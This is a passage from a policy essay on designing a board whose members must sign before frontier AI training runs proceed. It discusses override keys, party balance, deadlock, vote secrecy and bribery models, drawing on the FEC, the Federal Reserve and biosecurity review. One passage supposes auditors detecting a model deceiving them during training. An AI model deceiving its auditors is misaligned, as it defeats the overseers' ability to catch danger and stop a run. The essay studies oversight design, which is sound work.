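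The hardware has to match the legal rules for override. If the minister held a key that could replace the five signatures, he could use it secretly, and compliance with the duty to publish would depend on his honesty. One solution is to require a second key, held by an officer of the legislature who signs only after the vote. Another is to have no override key and require the members to sign as directed or resign. Three members who resigned together could then delay an order they thought unlawful until the government replaced them.

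How often a government should use the override depends on why it disagrees with the board. In the earlier example of a hundred proposed runs, the board refused nineteen, about fourteen of them mistakenly. An override could correct such mistakes, but a minister who knew no more than the board and reversed one of the nineteen refusals would release a dangerous run about one time in four. Only about one in 3,500 of the runs the board approves is dangerous, so a minister who is merely more optimistic about the same evidence would be taking a far greater risk than the board accepts. The case for an override is better when ministers accept the board's estimate of the danger but think the benefits justify the risk, since that is a political judgement.

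In that situation, the minister could change the acceptable level of risk for every developer and ask the board to decide again. This is closer to Canada's directive, which sets policy, and it leaves less room for favours than an order releasing one company's run. A minister could still write a general rule that happened to fit only one applicant, so the legislature would need to see which refusals the new rule would reverse.

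The person most likely to abuse an override is a head of government who controls the legislature. Publicity would do little to stop a popular leader, a president in a final term or anyone planning to use the finished model to stay in power. Such a leader could present the keyholders' refusal as obstruction by unelected experts and win the override vote on party lines. Requiring a two-thirds vote would make this harder, but a minority of legislators could then keep a mistaken refusal in force.

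Developers could abuse the override too. A company that expected ministers to reverse refusals would spend its money on lobbying them and treat the board's decision as negotiable. Keyholders might also become careless and refuse difficult cases so that the minister would have to take responsibility. The most tempting abuse is probably for a minister to privately threaten the board with a directive unless it changes its decision. Canada's law requires the minister and the governor to consult, so it cannot prevent such conversations. A keyholder law could require both sides to record them and give the record to the legislature.

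## Requiring party balance and planning for deadlock

Slow appointments and published overrides make it harder for a president to take over the board, but they do not reserve seats for opponents. American law often tries to do so with a party cap, which limits how many members may belong to one political party. Feinstein and Hemel (2018) report in *Partisan Balance With Bite* that more than half of the federal government's multimember agencies have one.

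### How party caps work

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces campaign finance law in civil cases. It has six seats, no party may hold more than three, and it needs four votes to open an investigation, impose a penalty or write a rule. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has five seats, and no party may hold more than three. The same is true of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which advises the Department of Energy on safety at nuclear weapons sites.

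A cap on members from one party gives the minority a veto only if the number of votes needed is larger than the cap. At the FEC, three members of one party cannot reach the required four votes alone. At the NRC, three commissioners from one party are a majority and can license a reactor over the objections of the other two. If the seven-member board had a cap of four, it would resemble the FEC, because four members could not supply the five signatures needed.

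Minority members can be useful even without a veto. Feinstein and Hemel describe one theory in which these members warn Congress when the majority strays from what legislators want, and another in which they stop like-minded colleagues from talking each other into extreme positions. Keyholders would often work with secret evidence, so a member with a reason to report problems would be especially valuable.

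The NRC's work is closer to a keyholder's than the FEC's is, since the NRC also decides whether private companies may operate something dangerous. But most of the evidence about deadlock comes from the FEC, whose members judge the candidates and parties that put them on the commission. Keyholders would have a smaller partisan stake in most applications, so they would probably split less often than the FEC does.

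### Whether the other party's members really differ

A president could obey a cap by appointing friendly members of the other party. A 1976 report for a Senate committee criticized presidents of both parties for doing this. Feinstein and Hemel checked this by using campaign donations to estimate the politics of 578 people appointed to 23 agencies between 1979 and 2014, including the FEC and both nuclear bodies. They placed each appointee on a scale from −2 (most liberal) to 2 (most conservative), where one unit is the standard deviation among all donors.

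The average gap between appointees from the president's party and those from the other party was 0.8 under Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan, then rose to 1.0 under George H. W. Bush, 1.6 under Bill Clinton, 1.7 under George W. Bush and 1.9 under Barack Obama. By the 2000s, Democrats appointed by a Republican president were almost indistinguishable from those appointed by a Democratic president.

The most likely explanation is that liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats became scarce, so presidents had few sympathetic candidates from the other party to choose from. If senators had been forcing presidents' choices, appointees would have differed more when the other party controlled the Senate, but Feinstein and Hemel found no sign of this. The pattern seems to have lasted at least until 2017. *Partisan Balance Requirements From Carter to Obama (and Trump)* describes how Donald Trump nominated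 Richard Glick, a lawyer for the Senate energy committee's Democrats, to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission.

The study measures who sits on these agencies, and Feinstein and Hemel caution that it does not show whether balanced agencies work better. Donations are also weak evidence of attitudes to AI. Four Republicans and three Democrats could disagree about taxes and abortion but all want faster AI development, perhaps because they had worked for the same developer. In that case, limiting how many members may come from one company might help more than a party cap.

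If AI becomes a partisan issue, the cap will bring in people who really disagree about it, but they will also be more likely to vote as blocs. A designer can't easily get the disagreement without the bloc voting.

### Can Congress limit the president's choice?

Critics argue that party caps interfere with the president's constitutional duties. Krotoszynski and colleagues, whose article Feinstein and Hemel discuss, object that the caps make presidents "rely on political enemies" to do executive work. This argument has grown stronger since *Trump v. Slaughter*. If officials must answer to the president, a law that makes him choose some of them from the other party seems to restrict the same power.

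*Slaughter* concerned dismissals, however, and did not decide whether caps are lawful. The best argument for them is that Congress has written party balance into laws on federal agencies for more than a century, as Amar (2025) points out in *Joining the Party*. A cap also leaves the president free to choose anyone who meets its terms, or to choose nobody.

Congress could not solve the problem by letting each party's leaders appoint their own keyholders. The FEC's original design let congressional leaders choose four of its six voting members, but the Supreme Court struck down that arrangement in 1976. Presidents have nominated the members since then, though Garrett (2025) notes in *Federal Election Commission* that party leaders in Congress apparently still influence the nominations.

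A cap is weak in practice because it limits one party's seats without guaranteeing any to the other. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) describes how the dismissals that led to *Slaughter* left the Federal Trade Commission with only two members, both Republicans. In July 2026, President Trump also dismissed both Democrats on the Election Assistance Commission, which certifies voting machines. Its one remaining Republican resigned, and KBIA's *President Trump cleans house at the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission* (2026) reports that the White House cited *Slaughter* as precedent.

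The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could become another example. It needs three members for a quorum, and three of its five seats were filled in September 2026. Senator Ron Wyden argues that the law would forbid three Republicans to run it alone (Keith 2026, *Wyden*). If he is right, every licence they renewed would be open to challenge. A keyholder law should settle in advance whether members of one party may act alone.

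One solution is to regulate the signatures instead of the appointments. The FEC adopted a similar internal rule in 2007. When it has fewer than four members, it can still approve some administrative matters by majority vote, but not if all the votes in favour come from one party. A keyholder law could likewise require at least one signature from outside the largest party, and the chips could enforce this by sorting the keys into groups. An empty opposition seat would then make a run harder to approve. The rule may also be safer in court than a cap, since it restricts how the board acts and not whom the president chooses. However, it makes one signature very important, which gives a president more reason to look for an opponent in name only.

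### How often the FEC splits

The Democratic commissioner Ann Ravel (2017) reported that the share of the FEC's closed enforcement cases that had included at least one deadlocked vote rose from 4.2 per cent in 2006 to 37.5 per cent in 2016. Over the same decade, civil penalties in these cases fell from more than $5.5 million a year to about $595,000.

In *Supplemental Responses*, Republican commissioners Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor gave Congress more detailed figures in 2023. They covered 451 cases that the commission discussed in closed session after 1 April 2019 and had closed by 1 May 2023. In 64 per cent of these cases, at least one vote ended with no position getting four votes, but every vote on the substance ended that way in only 14 per cent. Including another 168 cases that members settled by written vote without a discussion lowers the shares to 46.7 and 10.3 per cent.

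Cooksey and colleagues consider even the lower figures misleading, because members often propose motions they expect to lose, to test support or put a view on record. That is a fair objection to the first measure, but the second is a better guide to paralysis, and it suggests that members agreed on something in about nine cases out of ten. They may still have deadlocked on the important cases. Ravel says that in recent years the commission had split, or failed to hold violators fully accountable, in nearly every major case.

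Foley, a student who analysed the commission's votes with the political scientist Michael Franz, found that a three–three split was the most common result for enforcement cases, advisory opinions and rules. By contrast, the Washington Examiner's *Is FEC deadlock good or not?* puts ties at typically less than 5 per cent of substantive votes, occasionally rising to between 20 and 30 per cent. The two counts probably cover different votes, and including routine unanimous decisions makes deadlock look rarer.

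The Examiner article also argues that most ties come from disagreement about what the law means, since Republican commissioners often vote to clear Democrats. Some of their critics describe a similar pattern. According to the Investigative Reporting Workshop, Ravel and another former commissioner, Trevor Potter, told congressional leaders that Republican members largely refused to enforce the law against either party. Keyholders might split the same way, with one party's members inclined to approve runs and the other's to refuse them, whichever company applied.

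Party blocs can also break up. AllSides' *How the Federal Election Commission Went From Deadlock to Deregulation* (2024) summarises a news report that three Republicans and one Democrat had begun voting together to loosen limits on fundraising and spending. The four-vote rule requires some agreement across party lines, but one member siding with the other party is enough to meet it.

Deadlock is also partly intentional. The Congressional Research Service explains that Congress designed the FEC to guard against partisan enforcement, and the even split stops a governing party from using the commission to punish its rivals.

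### When the seats are empty

The FEC has had more trouble lately from vacancies than from tied votes. It needs four members for a quorum and has fallen below that number four times: for six months in 2008, for about nine months from September 2019, for most of the second half of 2020, and since the end of April 2025. By December 2026, the latest gap had lasted 19 months, the longest in the commission's history, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026). Since September 2019, the FEC has lacked a quorum nearly two-fifths of the time.

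The commission's only remaining members are two Democrats. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026) reports that the backlog of enforcement cases doubled in a year, from 154 to 307. In the twelve months before the commission lost its quorum, it closed 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in penalties. It has imposed no penalties since. President Trump nominated two Republicans in February 2026, but by early October the Senate had not held a hearing for either. Even if the Senate confirms both, the commission will have four members, and IVN's *No Referee in the Midterms?* points out that all four would have to agree on every enforcement decision.

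An empty FEC leaves campaigns freer to break the rules, whereas vacancies on the keyholder board would block training runs. Senators who want to stop frontier training might therefore oppose filling the seats, and an established company might lobby against it too, because its finished models would face no new competition.

### Two blocs on the seven-member board

Suppose the board has four members from one party and three from the other, and that each member is 70 per cent likely to approve a particular run. If all seven decide independently, the chance of at least five signatures is 21 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3² + 7 × 0.7⁶ × 0.3 + 0.7⁷, or about 65 per cent.

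If each party votes as a bloc, the larger party's four members cannot reach five signatures without the smaller party's three, so both parties have to approve and either can block the run. If the two blocs decide independently and each has the same 70 per cent chance of approving, the board approves the run 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent of the time.

The parties may not decide independently. If they always agreed, the figure would be 70 per cent. If one party tended to oppose whatever the other supported, the figure could fall as low as 40 per cent without either party becoming less willing to approve runs overall.

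Bloc voting also makes both kinds of mistake more common. With the one-in-five error rate used earlier, two blocs wrongly release 4 per cent of dangerous runs and wrongly block 36 per cent of safe ones, because the board now relies on only two judgements instead of seven. Party-line voting is therefore a safety problem even when neither party is trying to capture the board.

### Starting and stopping need separate rules

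When the board deadlocks, the chips keep doing whatever they were already doing. Suppose approving a run and stopping one each require signatures from five of seven keyholders. If three want to approve a new run and four want to refuse it, the run stays blocked. If the run began last month and the same four want to stop it because auditors have found signs that the model is deceiving them, it continues.

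A single voting rule would therefore help the more cautious party before a run starts and the less cautious party afterwards. The second effect occurs at the FEC, where a party that dislikes enforcement can usually prevent it by withholding its votes. Former commissioner Ellen Weintraub says in NPR's *The Federal Election Commission is down to 2 members* (2025) that it takes four votes to start an investigation and four to conclude one.

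Keyholders should be able to stop a run, at least temporarily, more easily than they can start one. The emergency procedure suggested earlier allows this by letting three keyholders prolong a suspension. Suppose each bloc has a 70 per cent chance of recognising a real danger. A rule requiring five signatures would stop a dangerous run 49 per cent of the time, while a rule requiring three would stop it 91 per cent of the time. The three-signature rule would also cause more false alarms. If each bloc wrongly sees danger in one safe run in five, it would interrupt 36 per cent of safe runs, compared with 4 per cent under the five-signature rule.

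Developers can usually save a training run and resume it later, so a short suspension mainly delays them and costs them money, but a long one could ruin a small company. The suspension might therefore end after 30 days unless a court extended it or five members voted to cancel the run.

The law also needs to say what a failed vote means. At the FEC, lawyers still disagree about this. In a statement published by the FEC (2022), Weintraub argued that a split vote on whether to pursue a case does not dismiss it, because dismissal needs its own majority vote. She was objecting to court decisions that had blurred the difference between a split vote and a dismissal. Meanwhile, UA.News' *US election commission without a quorum for 19 months* relays press reports that 95 of the FEC's unresolved cases are approaching the five-year limit for seeking penalties in court.

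A developer could be stuck in the same way if the board neither approved nor refused its application. The developer might then have no decision to appeal and no reasons to address in a new proposal. The law could treat an application as refused if it lacked five signatures after 60 days, and require every member who had not signed to explain why. If the board had too few members to decide, it should say so, since a refusal caused by vacancies would not reflect a judgment about the run's safety.

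### Ways out of a deadlock

The table compares the original board with several alternatives, all of which keep the five-signature rule. The second column uses the 70 per cent chance of approval, and the last two use the one-in-five error rate. Each party votes as a bloc, while nonpartisan members decide independently.

| Composition of the board | Chance of approval | Dangerous runs released | Safe runs blocked |
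|---|---|---|---|
| Seven independent members | 65% | 0.5% | 15% |
| Blocs of four and three | 49% | 4% | 36% |
| The same, with an extra vote for a chair from the larger bloc | 70% | 20% | 20% |
| Blocs of three and three, one nonpartisan | 49% | 4% | 36% |
| Blocs of two and two, three nonpartisans | 62% | 2% | 20% |

A chair with an extra vote breaks deadlocks by letting the larger party act alone, which defeats the purpose of the cap. If the parties took turns in the chair, developers would time their applications for a friendly chair. The FEC's chair does rotate but has no real power, according to the Brennan Center, a policy institute that wants to reform the commission. In an abstract on the Election Law Blog, election law scholar Dan Tokaji similarly argues against giving the FEC an odd number of members because it would let the dominant party enforce the law against its main competitor.

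One nonpartisan member makes no difference under a five-signature rule, because one party's three members plus the nonpartisan make only four. Three nonpartisans help considerably, because neither party then has a veto by itself. But it is hard to find people who are independent in more than name. Steven Walther served on the FEC as an independent, but Garrett notes that the Senate's Democratic leader had recommended him and that he often voted with the Democrats. The expert board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes might supply better candidates, although experts can also form blocs.

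Approvals that expire are the best remedy for a deadlock over whether to stop a run. If an approval lasted 60 days and renewal took five signatures, a divided board would stop the run by doing nothing. The chips could enforce this with the time-limited licences described earlier. But each renewal would let a party with three members demand something in return, and a long vacancy would end every approved run. The rule would be especially harmful for models already in public use, because a gap as long as the FEC's could switch off systems that hospitals and businesses relied on. Approvals for those models should therefore renew automatically unless three members object.

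Tokaji would send the FEC's tied votes to federal judges, who have life tenure and belong to neither bloc's leadership. According to Political Wire's *Democrats Use FEC Deadlock to Their Advantage* (2021), Democratic commissioners took a less direct route, using the four-vote rule to create further deadlock, apparently so that courts would have to step in.

If keyholders disagreed about whether the law covered a type of run, a judge could decide. If they disagreed about whether safety tests were convincing, a judge would probably know less than they did and might take months to rule. In that case, the court could instead check that each keyholder had applied the legal test and send the case back if not. It should not be able to supply missing signatures itself, because a president could then get a run approved by finding one sympathetic judge.

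### Countries with more than two parties

A party cap works best where two parties win nearly all the seats and oppose each other. Many American voters belong to neither major party, and a cap gives them no representation. A cap can also fail completely where parties govern in coalition. Hungary's Fidesz and its ally are formally separate parties, so a cap of four seats per party would have let one take four seats and the other three.

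The law could apply the cap jointly to all parties that support the government, or it could allocate seats in proportion to votes. Suppose five parties win 38, 27, 17, 11 and 7 per cent. The D'Hondt method, a common formula for allocating parliamentary seats, would give them 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0 seats on the board. If each party voted as a bloc with a 70 per cent chance of approving, the board would reach five signatures 59 per cent of the time, and only the largest party could block a run alone. The two largest parties could together approve a run without any other party, which would be dangerous if they governed together.

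An international board might include countries with only one legal party. It would need a limit based on nationality rather than party, like the rule that no two judges of the International Court of Justice may come from the same country. Allied governments could still act together under that limit, so a treaty might also have to require signatures from more than one alliance.

### Early signs of paralysis

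The FEC's history suggests several things to watch before a board stops working altogether.

- **Vacancies and expired terms.** Sebold, in *The Toothless Tiger*, found that FEC members agreed less often when fewer of them were present. Members who stay on after their terms end keep a board open, but they can also hide the fact that nobody is choosing successors.
- **Nominees who wait.** One FEC nominee waited 976 days for confirmation, according to IVN.
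- **Cases in which every vote splits.** This share is more informative than the number of cases with any split vote. A rise would be most worrying among applications that the board's own staff considered straightforward.
- **Quarrels over administration.** The Brennan Center reports that FEC members often cannot agree even on staffing. UA.News relays that twelve critically important senior posts are now vacant.
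- **A growing backlog.** Legislators should compare it with the number of new applications, since a busy board can have a long queue without being deadlocked.
- **Changes in what developers do.** A former FEC lawyer told CBS News that campaigns were testing the limits of the law more often because they expected no enforcement. Developers who expected no decision might split a large run into pieces just below the threshold or move it abroad, and applications would then fall while the use of chips continued to rise.

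## Deciding whether individual votes are published

Somebody has to record how each member votes to find out whether the board is splitting along party lines, and legislators have to decide whether to publish that record. Published votes let people judge keyholders individually, so a careful member does not have to share the blame for a colleague who signs whatever a former employer submits. Publication also helps people with worse motives, because it shows a president who can dismiss keyholders which ones to dismiss, a developer which ones to hire later, and a criminal whether a bribe or threat has worked.

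### Buying the board for six dollars

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) showed that bribing seven people can cost far less than bribing one if the briber can see how everyone voted and pay extra for decisive votes.

Suppose a developer wants the seven-member board to approve a dangerous run. Every keyholder opposes it, and none would release it for less than $10 million if the decision were hers alone. The developer approaches six of them with the same offer: one dollar for signing, plus $10 million if the signature proves decisive, meaning that the run would have failed without it. Each of the six can then work out what to do:

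- If three or fewer of her colleagues sign, the run stays blocked whatever she does, so she may as well take the dollar.
- If exactly four sign, her signature releases the run. The $10 million makes up for the harm to her, and she is still a dollar ahead.
- If five or six sign, the run goes ahead without her, so again she may as well take the dollar.

Signing pays better in every case, so all six sign. The run now has one more signature than it needs, so no single signature was decisive and the developer owes six dollars. If one of the six had refused, the other five would all have been decisive and the developer would have owed them $50 million. Talking beforehand does not help the keyholders unless they can make binding agreements, because each still gains by signing. The scheme works only if the keyholders believe the developer's promise.

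In the 2004 working version, Dal Bó mainly analyses three voters under simple majority, but the result holds for committees of any size and any rule short of unanimity. The briber needs one more vote than the rule requires, so that no single voter can change the outcome. The same scheme can block a safe run.

| Signatures needed | Members to approach for a nearly free release | Members to approach for a nearly free block |
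|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 of 7 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 of 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 7 of 7 | Impossible: all seven are decisive, at $70 million | 2 |

A unanimity rule therefore protects well against a developer buying an approval but poorly against a rival buying a refusal.

Few bribers would offer a public official such an odd contract, but a simpler approach exploits the same weakness. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* discusses the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa. A witness's testimony suggests that he tried to persuade jurors he had already bought the others. People who think the result is settled will sell their votes for less. Threats work in a similar way. If each keyholder expects her colleagues to give in to the president, she will expect to lose her job if she refuses, without stopping the run. If they all give in, the president doesn't have to dismiss anyone.

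### When the briber cannot check

If votes are secret, the developer cannot tell who signed or which signatures were decisive. It can still promise to pay if the run goes ahead, but a keyholder who dislikes the run has no reason to help release it unless the payment covers her whole loss. The developer therefore has to offer $10 million to each of five members, which raises the total price from six dollars to about $50 million.

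In Dal Bó's analysis, a flat payment for signing, with no extra for decisive votes, also costs the briber about $50 million, even when votes are public. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* is less reassuring about flat payments. In its model, each member accepts a smaller bribe when the briber buys more votes than needed, because her own vote is then less likely to change the outcome.

The vote count has to be secret as well as the names, because a result of 7–0 reveals every vote. Dal Bó notes that a briber who knows only the totals could in theory still devise offers that cost very little, but everyone would have to know about everyone else's offer. In a general election, the briber would have to advertise the bribes in the newspapers, whereas seven keyholders could be told at a single meeting.

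Secret votes are also dangerous if they are hidden only from the public. Dal Bó concludes that if a briber has a spy on the committee, publishing the votes is strictly better, because the public then knows as much as the briber. A president may be able to learn what a secret board did in several ways, including by asking the officials who run it, and a developer might plant an employee among the board's staff.

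Publishing votes also offers some protection, because a keyholder who openly signs for a dangerous run may lose her reputation. Suppose this penalty is worth $2 million to her, whether or not the run goes ahead. Under Dal Bó's formula, adapted to the seven-member board, the developer must cover the penalty for six people, which costs $12 million. If the votes were secret and the public blamed the whole board for a bad release, buying five members would cost $60 million. The two costs are equal only when the penalty reaches $50 million, five times the keyholder's loss from the run itself.

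Outsiders also have to be able to recognise a bad vote, or publication will encourage pandering. Dal Bó therefore favours secrecy unless the pressure on individuals is both strong and well informed. When it is, public votes also let the public remove the corrupt members and keep the honest ones, which is difficult under secrecy because all seven look equally guilty.

Another remedy is to let members change the voting rule after hearing the offers. In Dal Bó's version, they first vote secretly on whether to require unanimity for this decision, then vote openly on the proposal. The six-dollar offer fails because the members can require unanimity, which makes every vote decisive. If any three keyholders could impose unanimity, the developer would have to pay five of them in full, about as much as under secret voting. If one member could impose it, the price would be $70 million, but a single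 member who disliked AI could then veto every run.

### Members who care about their careers

Most keyholders will never be offered a bribe, but nearly all will care what others think of their judgement. Economists call this a career concern, and its effect on votes depends on what outsiders can see.

When outsiders see only the board's decision, they judge every member by it. Levy (2007) argues in *Decision making in committees* that members of a secretive committee then lean towards the option the voting rule already favours. If accepting a reform takes a supermajority, they vote against reforms more often. Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), discussing an earlier version of Levy's model in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, explain that members who know they are not very able hide it by voting for the option that needs fewer votes. On the seven-member board, that option is refusal, which takes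 only three votes.

The size of this effect on keyholders is unknown, but a small shift would matter. Suppose secrecy makes each member five percentage points more likely to refuse any run, safe or dangerous. With the error rate used earlier, the five-of-seven board would then block 24 per cent of safe runs, up from 15 per cent, and release 0.1 per cent of dangerous ones, down from 0.5 per cent. Levy also finds that a secretive committee can decide better than an open one if it has the right voting rule. If votes were secret, a designer might lower the quorum to four, and the board would then block 7 per cent of safe runs and release 1.2 per cent of dangerous ones.

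The effect disappears when votes are public, but other distortions can take its place. *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees* (Mattozzi and Nakaguma, 2022) models a committee whose members differ in competence, have personal biases and may abstain. Publication makes competent members vote for the answer they know to be right rather than the one they prefer. It also makes incompetent members vote when they should abstain and leave the decision to better-informed colleagues, because abstaining looks like ignorance. Public voting therefore gives better decisions than secret voting when biases are large, and worse ones when they are small.

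Mattozzi and Nakaguma tested this in a laboratory experiment that varied the size of the bias and the reward for voting correctly, which stood in for reputation. When biases were large, significantly more informed participants voted correctly under public voting. When biases were small, significantly more uninformed participants abstained under secret voting. The second result is less relevant to keyholders because a missing signature counts as a refusal, so they effectively cannot abstain. A board full of party nominees or former developers would have large biases, which is an argument for publishing its votes. But those members may also have the strongest ties to somebody who could reward or punish them for their votes.

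### What happened when the Federal Reserve's discussions became public

The best evidence on real committees comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. Nineteen officials take part in its meetings and twelve of them vote. Staff had long taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, chairman Alan Greenspan discovered and disclosed that transcripts had survived. The Federal Reserve agreed to publish them and soon extended the policy to future meetings, with a five-year delay. Researchers can compare what members said when they thought they were speaking privately with what they said once they knew the public would read it.

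The committee had always published its votes, so this was a test of publishing the discussion. But the transcripts also show how much disagreement the published votes had concealed. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, compared the transcripts with the votes for 1989 to 1997. In corrected figures, voting members spoke against Greenspan's proposed interest rate 11.8 per cent of the time but officially dissented only 7.5 per cent of the time. Officials without a vote at that meeting disagreed 19.3 per cent of the time. Meade cites a larger gap at the US Supreme Court in the late nineteenth century, when justices disagreed in 40 per cent of private conference votes and 9 per cent of official ones. Published votes on training runs would probably understate disagreement too.

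In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Meade and Stasavage found that members were less likely to disagree aloud with Greenspan after 1993. The result held after they adjusted for economic conditions and the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts. As a check, they ran the same analysis on the votes, which had been public all along and so should not have changed, and found no effect.

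The raw counts are harder to interpret. Swank and colleagues used Meade's data to compare 32 meetings before the change with 32 after it.

| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements voiced by voting members | 48 | 27 |
| of which by governors | 17 | 5 |
| Dissenting votes | 35 | 13 |
| of which by governors | 16 | 2 |

Dissenting votes fell even more sharply than spoken disagreement, so the transcripts may not explain the whole decline. Members could have had less to argue about, but Swank and colleagues doubt this because the committee changed interest rates ten times in the later period and five times in the earlier one.

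They suggest instead that members moved their debate out of the formal meeting. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would lead members to agree on their positions privately beforehand and use the formal meeting to announce them. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, later described frank discussion at the governors' own meeting the day before the formal one. The heads of the regional Federal Reserve banks did not attend the governors' meeting, and their dissents fell less than the governors' did. Lacker (2024) reports that dissents by governors almost disappeared in the late 1990s, while those by the regional heads became frequent again during and after the recession of 2007 to 2009. The rule on transcripts was the same in both periods, so it cannot be the only influence on dissent.

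In Swank and colleagues' theory, publishing the formal discussion achieves nothing if every member attends a private discussion beforehand. If some members are left out, the others may decide with less information, which is typically worse than holding the formal discussion behind closed doors. On a party-balanced board, the four members of the larger party could meet the night before, and the public hearing would then consist of two prepared statements.

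Publication can also make members prepare better. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used software to sort the transcripts by topic and measure how each person spoke. Meetings became more scripted and more focused on numbers, and members interrupted each other less. To separate the effect of publication from changes in the economy, they compared newcomers with experienced members, who had less need to build a reputation.

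Newcomers changed in two ways. In the discussion of the economy, which members prepare for, they used more figures and covered more topics. In the more spontaneous policy discussion, they interjected less, kept to fewer topics and used less dissenting language. Hansen and colleagues read the first change as greater effort and the second as conformity. To find out which mattered more, they measured whose topics other members later took up. Newcomers gained influence, especially over Greenspan, which suggests that the extra preparation was worth at least as much as the lost candour.

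A later paper, *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026), estimates how often members were right by fitting a model of voting and reputation to data from 1970 to 2008. Publication reduced dissent on average but raised the overall chance of a correct recommendation, mainly because members suppressed their policy biases to look competent. Publication did better in recessions and worse in booms. A recommendation counts as correct if it suits the state of the economy in the model, so the finding depends on the model being roughly right.

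Together, these studies weaken the claim that openness ruins deliberation. They provide less evidence about keyholders, because correct refusals, unlike good decisions on interest rates, may never earn them credit.

### Central banks and drug panels

Central banks differ on whether to name individual votes. The Bank of England publishes how each of the nine members of its Monetary Policy Committee voted. The European Central Bank has published accounts of its monetary policy discussions since 2015, but without attributing views or votes to anyone. Dissents at the Bank of England averaged 17 per cent over the years from 1998 that Meade cites, more than twice the Federal Reserve's rate. The Bank of England and the Federal Reserve both name their dissenters, so publication alone does not produce agreement. How colleagues and the chair treat a dissenter probably matters as much.

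The European Central Bank has a particular reason to keep individual votes secret, because most of the people who vote on interest rates head a national central bank. If their votes were public, each government could see whether its own governor had put the country first, and could press the governor to do so. Dal Bó considers secrecy sensible where members face that kind of pressure, and openness more suitable where they do not. Members of an international board of keyholders would face similar pressure. For example, if a Japanese or German member refused a run that Washington wanted, publishing the votes would make that member easier to punish.

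Keyholders could cast sealed votes that the board opens together, and each member's vote could still be published. Advisory committees at the US Food and Drug Administration, which are panels of outside experts who advise the agency on questions such as whether a drug is safe and effective, already vote simultaneously. Members used to vote aloud, one after another, so the last to speak already knew how the vote was going. From 2007, the agency moved to simultaneous voting, after which each member's name and vote go on the record. For keyholders, this would address herding, because a junior member could not copy a famous colleague's vote, but it would not address corruption, because a briber could still check how each member voted.

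### Dangerous research

A closer comparison comes from biology. By 2011, laboratories led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, unanimously recommended that journals leave out the details. In March 2012, after considering revised papers, the board voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's.

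Even without names, that count showed that a third of the voters still objected to one of the papers, which a bare announcement would have hidden. But Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained in a leaked letter that the meeting had been arranged to favour the outcome it reached. A record of votes would not reveal whether officials had chosen the evidence, so a keyholder board would also need to publish who briefed its members.

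The United States later used a much more secretive process. Under a 2017 framework, a group within the Department of Health and Human Services reviewed research that might make dangerous pathogens more transmissible or deadly before the department funded it. The department did not name the reviewers or publish their assessments. In 2019, journalists revealed that the group had cleared further work by the Fouchier and Kawaoka laboratories. Other scientists objected that outsiders could not check the reviewers' reasoning or conflicts of interest.

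This review process is probably the nearest existing parallel to a keyholder board, since a few experts decided in advance whether dangerous work could proceed. The reviewers controlled only government money, so a privately funded laboratory did not need their approval. The secrecy may have spared them harassment, but it also prevented anyone from using the record to defend their decisions. The White House issued a replacement policy in 2024. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it and suspended federal funding for the most dangerous work in the meantime.

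### Judges without faces

Colombia and Peru hid the identities of judges because criminals and insurgents were killing them. Colombia used anonymous judges in drug and terrorism cases until 1999, and Peru used them in terrorism and treason cases from 1992 to 1997. The judges sometimes sat behind a one-way mirror and spoke through a device that distorted their voices.

Human rights bodies ruled against the Peruvian system. In 1997, the UN Human Rights Committee found that Peru had denied a fair trial to Víctor Polay, the leader of an armed group, because a court of anonymous judges could not guarantee independence or impartiality. In *Castillo Petruzzi v. Peru* (1999), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights objected that defendants who did not know who their judges were could not assess the judges' competence or challenge them for bias.

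A company that has been refused a training run has much less at stake than a prisoner facing a life sentence, so a court might allow a licensing board more secrecy. The objection about bias still applies, because a developer could not discover that an anonymous keyholder owned shares in its main competitor. Anonymity is also poor protection against an elected leader, because whoever appoints the keyholders knows their names.

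Secret votes protect less against physical threats than against bribes. They make it pointless to threaten a keyholder into signing, because nobody can check that she did. But somebody who wants to stop all frontier training does not need to check votes, because killing or frightening away three members would be enough. Bodyguards and prompt replacements protect against that danger better than a secret ballot does.

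### Separating identity, vote, reasons and outcome

Secrecy involves several separate choices, though people arguing about it often treat it as one. A board could publish its decisions without the votes, or the votes without the reasons.

| What the board hides | What this protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Members' identities | Threats from strangers | Nobody outside can check for conflicts of interest |
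| Individual votes | Bribes and punishments aimed at one person | Careless or partisan members escape blame |
| Reasons | Leaks of trade secrets or dangerous methods | Applicants cannot correct a faulty proposal, and critics cannot test the board's reasoning |
| Outcomes | Tipping off rivals about a planned run | The public cannot tell whether the board ever refuses anyone |

The case for hiding identities is weak except where officials face a real risk of murder. Outcomes should normally be public too, without the applicant's name if necessary, because a board that hid its refusals could not show that it was independent. The board can usually publish some of its reasons. It could issue a single statement that describes the safety problem but leaves out the method.

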